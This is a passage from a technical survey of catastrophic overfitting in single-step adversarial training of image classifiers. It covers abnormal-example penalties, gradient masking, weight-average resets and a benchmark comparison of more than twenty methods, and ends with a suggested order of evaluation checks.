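### Penalising attacks that lower the loss

The rising-loss penalty uses batch averages, which can hide a few images on which the attack already fails. Lin, Yu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, look for those images individually. They call an attacked image abnormal if the gradient step lowers its loss:

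L(x + η + δ) < L(x + η)

Here η is the random start and δ is the step from it. In a random-start run at ε = 16/255 that collapsed in epoch 9, a few abnormal examples existed before the collapse. Their number grew 19-fold at the onset of the collapse and reached about 66 times its earlier level in the next epoch. During the collapse, accuracy under PGD fell from its peak to nearly zero in 18 updates, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70.

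According to Lin and colleagues, training on abnormal examples distorts the network, and the distortion produces more abnormal examples. To test this, they dropped abnormal examples from training. The collapse still happened, but later, which suggests that these examples speed it up but are not its only cause.

Their penalty acts on the network instead. If n of the m images in a batch are abnormal, it equals

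λ₁ · (n/m) · [ λ₂A + λ₃ max(B − C, 0) ]

A is the average fall in loss among the abnormal examples. B is the average squared change in their logits during the step, and C is the same average for the normal examples. Using C as the reference allows logits to change under attack, as long as they change no more for abnormal examples than for normal ones.

The factor n/m acts as an automatic weight on the other terms, although Lin and colleagues say that the formula penalises the number of abnormal examples. A tiny change in the model's parameters usually leaves that number unchanged, so n/m has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. In a batch of 128 images, an increase from 2 abnormal examples to 70 would make the penalty 35 times as strong, even if A, B and C stayed the same.

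The method needs no extra attacked images and, by Lin and colleagues' count, no extra backward passes. They report that it prevented collapse across budgets, datasets and architectures with negligible added computation. It has three weights to tune.

The definition misses weak attacks that still raise the loss slightly. For example, the single-step attack on the adversarially trained Inception v3 still raised the error rate a little. An image whose loss rises slightly under a one-step attack counts as normal, and the penalty does not account for how much higher the loss could go.

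### Whether training can mask the penalty

Several of these penalties use points chosen with the network's own gradient. Training could therefore make the penalty ineffective in the same way it makes the attack ineffective, by producing a loss surface that appears safe at the chosen points but leaves the network vulnerable elsewhere.

These penalties can miss a high loss between the points they check. Suppose we add 0.5 · sin²(πj/4) to the straight network's loss, where j is the perturbation in pixel levels. The new term and its slope are both zero at 0, 4 and 8 levels, so FGSM still moves to 8, where the loss is still 0.60. CURE compares the gradients at 0 and 8, and the rising-loss penalty compares the losses at steps of 4 and 8, so neither penalty changes. But at 2 levels the loss is now 0.87, which means the prediction is wrong.

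GradAlign and ELLE use random points, so their penalties are more likely to detect such a ripple. The ripple reverses the slope for nearly half of GradAlign's noise values, which raises the average penalty from zero to almost 1. ELLE's three points rarely all fall where the ripple has no effect.

Sampling random points is less thorough for an image with 3,072 values because typical noise is almost perpendicular to any particular attack direction. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found much larger linear-approximation errors along FGSM perturbations than along random ones. LLR searches for the worst error instead, but it follows gradients that could be misleading. Certified training replaces sampled points with a mathematical bound on the network's behaviour across the whole perturbation budget, and *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* investigates it as another way to prevent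 catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that gradient alignment correlated very closely with the cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations in all their runs, so alignment measured with random points did track the attack's failure. When they replaced the random point with the FGSM image, GradAlign still prevented collapse, unlike the similar penalty that He and colleagues tested.

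Independent attacks are a better test for gradient masking than the value of the penalty. Vivek and Babu checked whether iterative attacks beat single-step ones on their networks, whether direct attacks beat transferred ones, and whether accuracy fell to zero at large perturbation budgets. The networks passed all three checks, but none of the checks used a gradient-free attack.

AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, which can expose gradient masking. At 8/255, GradAlign's robust accuracy was 47.6% under PGD and 44.5% under AutoAttack, while that of random-start FGSM was 45.1% and 42.8%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion take the similar drops as evidence that GradAlign does not benefit from masking. At 16/255, GradAlign's accuracy fell further, from 28.9% to 20.6%, but N-FGSM lost about as much without a penalty that could mask gradients. The larger drop therefore probably reflects how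 much PGD overestimates robustness at 16/255. GradAlign's 20.6% is also still far above the near-zero accuracy of a network that has undergone catastrophic overfitting.

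## Weight drift: detecting a collapse and undoing it

The remedies so far change the training attack or the loss to prevent a collapse, while Wong and colleagues stop training when a PGD check detects one. Another option is to move the weights back to a robust state and continue training. Pan does this with the weight average, which stayed robust while the network collapsed.

### A collapse recorded every 100 batches

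Pan trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. After every batch, the average w̄ moved slightly toward the current weights w:

w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w

Every 100 batches, Pan saved both sets of weights. The collapse happened between two of these checkpoints.

| Current weights | Last robust checkpoint | Next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
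| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD direction | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged network kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout, with a cosine between 0.75 and 0.83. To measure this, Pan had to recompute the means and variances that the network's normalisation layers store during training, because with the old values the averaged network did no better than guessing.

In a second recording, with checkpoints every 25 batches, the fall took about 75 batches. Of the held-out images that were robust at the start of the recording, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. Images that became vulnerable early tended to have small margins on the clean image, and the order was similar in a separately trained network (rank correlation 0.48). However, monitoring the low-margin images did not give an earlier warning.

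The cosine between the two attack directions gave an early warning, beginning to fall 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy did. Computing it on one batch in every 50 would add about 10% to the gradient computations of FGSM training. Checks once per epoch were much less useful. The statistics that Pan tried gave a warning in only 3 of 11 collapses from published training curves, and gaps of 15 points between FGSM and PGD accuracy also occurred in healthy runs.

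A weak attack can miss the collapse altogether, as three-step PGD did in Pan's run. If the gradient keeps its sign, three steps of 2/255 move the input 6/255 in the FGSM direction, and a collapsed network can still be accurate at that distance.

### A path that barely changes the training loss

Pan then measured the loss and the robustness between the average and the current weights, on the straight line

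w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), with α from 0 to 1

The experiment used 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it. Pan recomputed the training attack at every point on the line between each pair. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% on all 12 lines. On the six lines from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, with a sharp bend at α between 0.6 and 0.8.

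*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) had found a similar contrast along a path between two separately trained networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. The ordinary loss had no barrier along the path, but the loss under attack did. In Pan's experiment, even the loss under the training attack is nearly flat.

Pan found that the training loss was no lower at the collapsed end of the path, and concluded that the network "wandered sideways off a plateau" instead of finding a better minimum. This challenges the idea that a lower training loss drives the collapse. In the cubic and bent-network examples, by contrast, the training loss does fall as the gradient becomes misleading.

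The experiment may understate what training gains from a collapse. Each line starts at the average, which often has a lower loss than the individual weights it combines, so the comparison could miss an improvement in the current weights from before the collapse to after it.

The percentage also depends on how Pan measured the loss. Training used label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads 40% of the target probability across the classes. With ten classes, the lowest possible smoothed loss is about 1.44, and guessing gives 2.30. If the measured loss included this smoothing, a 7.5% change from a loss of 1.8 would be 0.135, about a sixth of the range between those two values.

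### Does anything pull the weights back?

Pan argues that training cannot correct a movement that its loss hardly registers. For a direction v in weight space and a learning rate η, the average update along v is

−η (∇L · v)

If the loss is flat along v, this is close to zero. Differences between batches can still push the weights along v, and on average nothing pushes them back.

Training can sometimes undo a collapse. In the random-start run by Li, Wang and colleagues, the model recovered within a few batches. The random start may have let the attack find harmful perturbations again, which would raise the training loss and restore the missing corrective gradient.

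Pan's explanation for the average's robustness, that averaging cancels random drift in the weights, has a gap. If each of T updates adds an independent random displacement with variance σ², the total displacement has variance σ²T, and the average of the running total over those updates has variance of about σ²T/3, which also grows with T. The variance of the average shrinks as σ²/T, as Pan claims, only if the total displacements at different times are independent, in which case the weights do not drift away.

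A simpler explanation is that the average lags behind the weights. If the weights jumped to a new position and stayed there, the average would cover only 5% of the distance in 100 batches and half of it in about 1,400. The published training curves fit this explanation. In four of the 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the weights did. In the other seven, it did not collapse within the 100 epochs of training. In all nine CIFAR-100 runs where Pan could recover the timing, the average collapsed 1 to 29 epochs after the weights.

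Pan calls the propositions informal and accepts that the assumption of unbiased drift fails for plain FGSM training, where the weights drift persistently in one direction and the average moves with them. The interpolation experiment used plain FGSM training, so it is not direct evidence of random drift.

### Resetting the weights to their average

The reset needs an average that stays robust, so Pan designed a different training method to go with it. It trains on clean images and penalises differences between the logits for clean and attacked images, using both their squared distance and the nuclear norm from NuAT. The reset rule works as follows:

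1. After each epoch, measure accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images.
2. Compare it with the best value so far in the run.
3. If it is more than 8 points lower, replace the weights with their running average and continue training.
4. Wait at least three epochs between resets, and allow no more than five in a run.

Pan follows a benchmark protocol that already includes this check for choosing the final checkpoint, so the rule adds almost no computation. The training method itself needs three forward passes per batch. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD training.

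The threshold came from earlier runs. Over 600 healthy epochs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of every observed collapse it was at least 9.6 points below. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack for different thresholds and for alternatives to the rule.

| Method | Accuracy in each run |
|---|---|
| Reset after a drop of 3 points | 50.42%, 49.90%, 50.54% |
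| 5 points | 50.72%, 50.43%, 50.57%, 50.63% |
| 8 points | 50.19%, 50.40%, 50.61%, 50.60% |
| 10 points | 7.94% |
| 12 points | 50.40%, 7.84% |
| Reset at epoch 18, without a check | 49.99% |
| Fall back to the penalised loss instead of resetting | 7.05% |
| Weak continuous pull toward the average | 50.45%, 50.29%, 50.39%, 7.14%, 50.11% |
| Stronger continuous pull | 8.15% |

The 10-point run was identical to one of the 8-point runs through epoch 18. The 8-point rule then triggered at the first bad epoch, and the network finished at 50.61%. The 10-point rule triggered one epoch later, after the average had deteriorated, and the network finished at 7.94%. A lower threshold seems safer, since even the unnecessary resets at 3 points did little damage.

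The reset at epoch 18 rescued the same run without any detection, which suggests that returning to the average restores robustness. The reset required knowing in advance when the run would collapse, so it is useful only as a control.

The continuous pull depended on the difference between the averaged network's predictions on clean images and the current network's predictions on attacked images. In the run that failed, the decline was slow, and this difference never became large enough to activate the pull.

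### How many runs the reset saved

Without resets, two of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, finishing with 7.57% and 7.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the 8-point rule, none of the four collapsed. Only one of them triggered the rule (three times according to Pan's text, four according to the results table), so resets can have prevented a collapse in at most one run.

The other run that had collapsed, with random seed 1, stayed robust under the rule, but no resets occurred, so the rule cannot have prevented a collapse. Pan notes that adding measurements during training changes the random numbers and can change which runs collapse. This may explain why the run did not collapse again.

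The rule would also have missed the original collapse. Pan describes a failed network with the same test results as the seed-1 run, 92.6% on clean images and 25.6% under 50-step PGD. Its PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images stayed high, at 59.2%, and its attack cosine was still 0.85. Pan concludes that the network had memorised the validation distribution. That would be surprising, because it never trained on those images. Part of the gap could come from comparing a 10-step attack with a 50-step one.

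Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could also be as high as 53% given four runs without a collapse. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the method reached 27.15% over four runs and 20.47% over three, but the rule never triggered. Those results therefore support the training method, with penalty weights tuned for each dataset, but not the reset.

Resetting the weights did not fix plain FGSM training. Final accuracy under AutoAttack was 38.34%, about the same as the benchmark's result for the averaged weights from an ordinary FGSM run. Without the limit on resets, the rule triggered 68 times in 100 epochs, each time restoring averaged weights that were themselves losing robustness. Resets also failed in all three runs of a version of Pan's method with strong penalties and only two forward passes per batch, where the best results were between 5% and 8%.

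### Averages that collapse with the network

Other studies confirm that an average can collapse too. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* trained an 18-layer ResNet with random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10 and compared two kinds of average. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

| Weights evaluated | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Current weights | 37.07% | 0.0% |
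| Average with a fixed decay rate | 45.15% | 0.0% |
| Average with an adaptive decay rate | 46.63% | 46.57% |

The fixed average used a decay rate κ of 0.999, so it followed the weights about twice as fast as Pan's. It improved the best checkpoint by 8 points, but the gain did not last to the end of training. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) found no benefit from ordinary averaging with random-start FGSM. Both papers attribute these failures to the average accumulating weights trained on ineffective attacks.

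The adaptive version is meant to keep those weights out of the average. It computes Λ, the ratio of accuracy on the attacked training images to accuracy on the clean ones. When Λ exceeds a threshold ν, it raises the decay rate to κΛ/ν, which gives the newest weights less influence. The published formula can produce a rate above 1, such as 1.12 when Λ = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. This would push the average away from the current weights, so a practical version would probably need to cap the rate.

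This check uses numbers that training already produces, but it relies on the one-step attack. In a collapse, accuracy on images attacked this way rises, and the ratio detects the failure. The ratio could miss a decline in which one-step accuracy stays in its normal range.

### Repairing the network with stronger attacks

In 2020, Li, Wang and colleagues used a similar detection rule to decide when to switch temporarily to PGD training. They tested one validation batch every 20 batches and trained with PGD-10 for 20 batches whenever robust accuracy dropped by more than 10 points. With this rule, random-start FGSM could train on a longer schedule, and its robust accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts rose from 46.1% to 48.4%. PGD training reached 51.7% but took 166 minutes, compared with 28 minutes for FGSM with the switch and 12 minutes without it.

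To check that the repair was real, they attacked a network just after it had recovered. Accuracy was 40.2% under PGD-10, 39.4% under the stronger PGD test and 38.7% under FAB, so the network's robustness was not specific to PGD-10. Unlike Pan's reset, this repair does not need a robust average, and it worked with zero-start FGSM. However, it needs the more compute-intensive attack after each collapse.

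### Restricting where the weights can go

If a collapse requires the weights to leave the region of healthy training, restricting their movement should prevent it. *Subspace Adversarial Training* tested this by saving weights twice per epoch before the collapse and extracting the 80 main directions in which they had moved. It then restarted from the initial weights and allowed updates only along those directions:

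w ← w − ηP(Pᵀg)

Here g is the gradient with respect to the weights, and the columns of P are the 80 directions. Training no longer collapsed, and robust accuracy rose from about 40% to nearly 50%. This supports the idea that a collapse requires weight changes in directions that healthy training hardly uses, although the restriction also blocks many other changes.

The same paper found that the weight gradients of individual training images grew during a collapse. Their average over a batch can stay small even when they are large, because they can cancel, as +5 and −5 do. Larger individual gradients make this average vary more between batches, which could speed up the random drift in Pan's account. Since the growth coincided with the collapse, it could also be a consequence.

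### Early layers or late layers

Lin and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time and measured the change in loss. They found that early layers become sensitive first. At peak robustness, the early layers were less sensitive than the late ones, but after the collapse they were the most sensitive.

Pan instead found the largest weight changes in the late layers. Eight groups of convolutional weights in the last two of the network's four stages accounted for 58% of the total squared change. The two results are compatible. Those two stages contain over 90% of the weights in a standard 18-layer ResNet, so the change per weight was probably larger elsewhere, and a small change in an early layer can affect everything after it.

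Lin and colleagues' remedy perturbs the weights during training in a direction that raises the loss, with the largest perturbations in the early layers. For layer l of L, the size is

λₗ = β · [1 − (ln l / ln(L + 1))^γ]

With 17 layers and γ = 1, the first layer receives β, the ninth 0.24β and the last 0.02β. The method computes the gradients for both the image and the weight perturbations in one backward pass. Lin and colleagues report that it prevents collapse. Zhao and colleagues quote 19.55% accuracy under AutoAttack for its best checkpoint at ε = 16/255. These results only weakly support Pan's account, because perturbations that raise the training loss do not follow a direction along which that loss is flat.

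Repairing only part of a collapsed network has had little success. Pan took the 20% of weight groups that had changed most and reset them to their values from a healthy checkpoint. This raised PGD-10 accuracy from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% at the healthy checkpoint. Resetting an equally large random selection instead lowered accuracy from 4.3% to 1.0%. The damage seems to be spread across the network, which is why Pan resets all the weights together.

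## How the methods compare under one protocol

The accuracies in the earlier sections come from different networks, training lengths and attacks, so they can rarely be compared directly. Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty training methods in one codebase, the FastAT Benchmark, and ran them under the same conditions.

### The protocol and the scores

Pan and Yao trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a closely related 18-layer network on Tiny-ImageNet. Each run lasted 100 epochs at ε = 8/255, with label smoothing and no images from outside the dataset. They ran each method with three random seeds.

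The protocol held out 1,000 training images for each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. The checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on those images was kept from each run, chosen from both the current weights and their running average. It was then tested with PGD, AutoAttack and a second strong attack called CR.

The table gives AutoAttack accuracy with its standard deviation over the three runs, and training time in seconds. Training took about as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10.

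| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 26.90% ± 0.17 | 19.77% ± 0.16 | 28,573 |
| PGD, no averaging | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 | 21.44% ± 0.23 | 17.04% ± 0.08 | 28,575 |
| NuAT | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 | 14.41% ± 3.29 | 10.20% ± 0.44 | 15,309 |
| LIET | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 | 26.64% ± 0.13 | 19.88% ± 0.09 | 11,463 |
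| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 2,647 | 26.29% ± 0.16 | 19.55% ± 0.11 | 11,200 |
| GAT | 49.15% ± 0.15 | 2,876 | 22.06% ± 0.08 | 11.33% ± 0.06 | 14,383 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 | 25.37% ± 0.14 | 17.87% ± 0.19 | 35,944 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 | 24.86% ± 0.46 | 18.79% ± 0.08 | 8,163 |
| ZeroGrad | 45.94% ± 2.19 | 1,924 | 25.00% ± 0.14 | 18.15% ± 1.11 | 8,219 |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 | 21.42% ± 2.24 | 16.33% ± 0.67 | 8,129 |
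| Smallest harmful step (SSAT) | 38.33% ± 1.55 | 2,121 | 18.83% ± 0.73 | 11.94% ± 0.12 | 9,459 |
| Zero-start FGSM | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1,996 | 16.62% ± 0.54 | 14.87% ± 3.77 | 8,109 |
| ELLE | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 2,943 | 21.21% ± 2.37 | 18.81% ± 0.21 | 19,270 |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. Their results clearly support this when PGD training is run without weight averaging. But the single-step methods all used averaging, which added 6 points to PGD training on CIFAR-10, so PGD training with averaging (the first row) is the fairer comparison. No single-step method beat it on either CIFAR dataset, and LIET's lead of 0.11 points on Tiny-ImageNet is smaller than the spread between PGD runs. LIET did come within half a point of it on CIFAR-10 in 37% of the time.

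The best single-step methods are hard to rank. NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI are within about 0.2 points of each other on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, LIET is the most robust of the three, but its clean accuracy is 50.5%, compared with 56.6% for FGSM-PGI and 57.6% for PGD with averaging. FGSM-PGI uses 18.6 GB of memory on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for LIET.

GradAlign is hard to justify at this budget. It was about as robust as N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 but took almost three times as long, and on Tiny-ImageNet it was slower and less robust than PGD training.

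NuAT was the best single-step method on CIFAR-10 but the worst in the table on the other two datasets, although Pan and Yao describe the rankings as broadly stable across datasets. Its settings may be partly responsible. Pan's own method, which uses the same nuclear-norm penalty, reached only 11.2% on CIFAR-100 with the CIFAR-10 weight of 4, and about 26% with a weight of 1. A shared training schedule therefore doesn't make a comparison fair by itself, because a poorly chosen penalty weight can still make a method fail.

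### Where PGD and AutoAttack disagree

AutoAttack almost always finds more errors than PGD, so some gap between the two is normal. On CIFAR-10, the gap was between 2.0 and 6.3 points for 19 of the 21 methods, all except SSAT and ELLE.

| Training method | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | PGD-50 minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 55.05% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 3.7 |
| LIET | 56.69% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 6.0 |
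| N-FGSM | 53.64% | 53.07% | 47.77% | 5.3 |
| Zero-start FGSM | 42.99% | 42.49% | 37.28% | 5.2 |
| SSAT | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33% | 13.1 |
| ELLE | 50.74% | 47.19% | 32.46% | 14.7 |

SSAT appears 9 points more robust than zero-start FGSM under PGD-50, but the difference is only 1 point under AutoAttack. The small spread between SSAT's runs suggests that all three networks masked their gradients to a similar degree.

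Kim and colleagues, who proposed SSAT, found a gap of less than 2 points in their own CIFAR-10 experiments. The benchmark's larger gap could come from its training settings or from how it selects checkpoints, because choosing the highest PGD-10 accuracy favours networks whose robustness PGD-10 overestimates.

ELLE's average includes at least one failed run. If two runs score a and the third scores b, the mean is (2a + b)/3 and the standard deviation is (a − b)/√3. ELLE's AutoAttack mean of 32.46% and standard deviation of 25.27 therefore give two runs at about 47% and one at 3%. The same calculation for PGD-50 gives 52% and 37%. The two good runs need not have scored identically, but the figures suggest that the failed network looked moderately robust under 50-step PGD and had almost no robustness under AutoAttack.

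The CR attack would have missed much of this failure. Its average for ELLE was 39.77%, which by the same calculation puts the failed network's accuracy at about 25%. CR and AutoAttack differed by more than one point only in this case and one other, the two where masking was most likely. The other was NuAT on CIFAR-100, where CR again gave the higher accuracy (17.66% compared with 14.41%).

A threshold for the gap does not carry over between datasets. On CIFAR-100, SSAT had a smaller gap than LIET (4.3 points versus 5.8), although it was much less robust.

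Pan found another sign of failure by comparing which images survived AutoAttack on different networks. Mostly the same images were hard to defend across sixteen healthy networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.39 for a collapsed network.

### Why zero-start FGSM still scores 37%

Zero-start FGSM normally ends training with almost no robustness at this budget, yet it scored 37.28% in the benchmark, with an ordinary gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy. The protocol kept a checkpoint that was still robust, and Pan attributes the score to the averaged weights, which collapse later than the current weights, if at all. The network's clean accuracy was only 69%, compared with about 80% for most of the other methods.

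The small spread of 0.30 points is not evidence of stable training either, because runs that all collapse at about the same time can leave behind equally good checkpoints.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports three noisy FGSM runs, one of which collapsed. That run used the benchmark's code, and its PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37. The protocol kept the checkpoint from epoch 33, which scored 39.21% under AutoAttack, while the other two seeds reached 49.34%. In the final results, the collapse appears only as a lower average and a spread of 5.85 points.

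Random-start FGSM has a similar spread on CIFAR-10. Its results are consistent with two runs at about 46% and one at 37%, which is close to the zero-start score.

A late collapse can affect the reported score even less. The same paper's method, ℓp-FGSM, collapsed on CIFAR-100 after the selected checkpoint, but its reported score was still 24.27% ± 0.57, just below that of N-FGSM. The benchmark therefore measures the best network that a method produces during training, so a method can score well without preventing catastrophic overfitting.

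### Comparisons by other groups

Pan is also the first author of LIET, FGSM-UAP and its two variants, and the CR attack. The benchmark's code is public, but LIET's high ranking needs confirmation from other researchers. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* comes from a separate group, but it takes LIET's score from the benchmark.

That paper does show why a common protocol matters. ℓp-FGSM replaces the FGSM step with

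δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · ( |gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q )^(q − 1), where ‖g‖_q = ( Σ |gⱼ|^q )^(1/q)

With q = 1, this is FGSM. Larger values of q, up to 2, change pixels with small gradients less. The method chooses q for each image, using a larger value when a few pixels dominate the gradient.

In the paper's own experiments with a wide ResNet at 8/255, ℓp-FGSM reached 51.3% accuracy under PGD-50 and N-FGSM reached 49.5%. Under the benchmark protocol, N-FGSM scored higher, with 53.1% to ℓp-FGSM's 52.0%. Adding a noisy start and a logit penalty to ℓp-FGSM raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 46.77% to 49.62%, close to LIET. These additions also increased its training time from 1.02 to 1.42 times that of FGSM.

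The benchmark covers only a perturbation budget of 8/255. At 16/255, the same paper reports PGD-50 accuracies of 37.2% for ℓp-FGSM, 26.2% for GradAlign, 25.1% for N-FGSM, 14.7% for ZeroGrad and 0.0% for random-start FGSM. The earlier experiments make the ranking of the other four methods plausible. ℓp-FGSM's 11-point lead is less certain, because PGD overestimates robustness most at large budgets and the method's smaller lead at 8/255 disappeared under the benchmark protocol.

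Teymourian and colleagues tested a wider range of datasets and architectures at 8/255, including two collections of small medical images, PathMNIST and TissueMNIST. They kept each method's settings fixed throughout. Their method, SORA, adapts the step size to how much the gradient changes during the step. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a wide ResNet on the CIFAR datasets and an 18-layer ResNet on the medical images.

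| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-start FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Random-start FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| NuAT | 7.1% | 2.5% | 10.4% | 9.9% |
| GradAlign | 43.6% | 7.7% | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| ELLE | 16.9% | 0.7% | 34.6% | 42.7% |
| N-FGSM | 45.3% | 23.7% | 1.9% | 48.2% |
| SORA | 45.0% | 23.8% | 35.5% | 47.1% |
| Two-step PGD | 42.7% | 22.3% | 40.8% | 46.8% |
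| PGD-10 | 47.2% | 25.2% | 50.7% | 48.6% |

Success on CIFAR-10 poorly predicted success on the other datasets. N-FGSM was the best single-step method in the table on CIFAR-10 but failed on PathMNIST, where its accuracy was 18.8% under PGD-10 and 1.9% under AutoAttack. NuAT also had much lower accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with 29.4% under PGD-10 and 7.1% under AutoAttack.

Two-step PGD was robust in all four settings and scored 5 points higher than SORA on PathMNIST. It needs only three gradients per image instead of two, so it is a sensible alternative when a single-step method proves unreliable on a new dataset.

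Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for the existing methods on PathMNIST, but found none that worked well both there and on CIFAR-10. Some of their figures need caution. For AAER, the penalty on abnormal adversarial examples, they report 14.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and 9.4% under PGD-10 on CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer ResNet. PGD-10 is the weaker attack and should not cause more errors, so the two averages may come from different runs.

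In both comparisons, NuAT does badly on Tiny-ImageNet, at about 10%. Their results differ for AAER combined with N-FGSM's strong noise. Pan lists this version at 8.74% with a spread of 11.65 points, while Teymourian and colleagues obtained a stable 15.7% for AAER with the same architecture. They did not include LIET as a baseline.

### An order of checks

These failures suggest testing a network in the following order after single-step training. The early checks need little computation and can rule out many bad networks before the slower checks begin.

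1. **Compare clean accuracy with the share of the most common class.** This catches networks that give every image the same label, which no attack can change. A wide ResNet trained with ELLE on PathMNIST scored 18.64% on clean images and under every attack, with no variation between runs, so it had probably failed in this way. It still scored higher under AutoAttack than N-FGSM, at 8.77%. The check cannot detect gradient masking.

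2. **Plot PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images for every epoch.** The curve shows a collapse that the best checkpoint's score would hide. It misses networks that PGD-10 cannot break, and a weaker attack, such as three-step PGD, can miss even an ordinary collapse.

3. **Compare the direction of the training attack with that of PGD.** One of Pan's collapsed networks had 43.2% PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images but only about 7.5% under AutoAttack. The cosine between the two directions was 0.055, which exposed the failure. A high cosine is not enough to clear a network, as Pan's seed-1 run showed.

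4. **Increase PGD from 10 steps to 50.** A large fall in accuracy means that the shorter attack was stopping too early. NuAT lost nearly 4 points in this way on CIFAR-100. SSAT lost less than 1 point on CIFAR-10, so extra steps would not have revealed its masking.

5. **Run AutoAttack on the full test set and record what each component finds.** If Square Attack, which uses no gradients, breaks images that the gradient-based attacks could not, the network is probably masking its gradients. On Pan's robust networks, FAB and Square Attack together lowered accuracy by at most 0.02 points. AutoAttack can still miss errors that an attack designed for the particular network would find.

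6. **Repeat the training with other seeds and list every result.** Separate scores reveal an occasional failure that an average such as ELLE's 32.46% obscures. Three runs are still too few to find rare failures. Success on one dataset also says little about another, so the runs should use the data and architecture intended for the final network.
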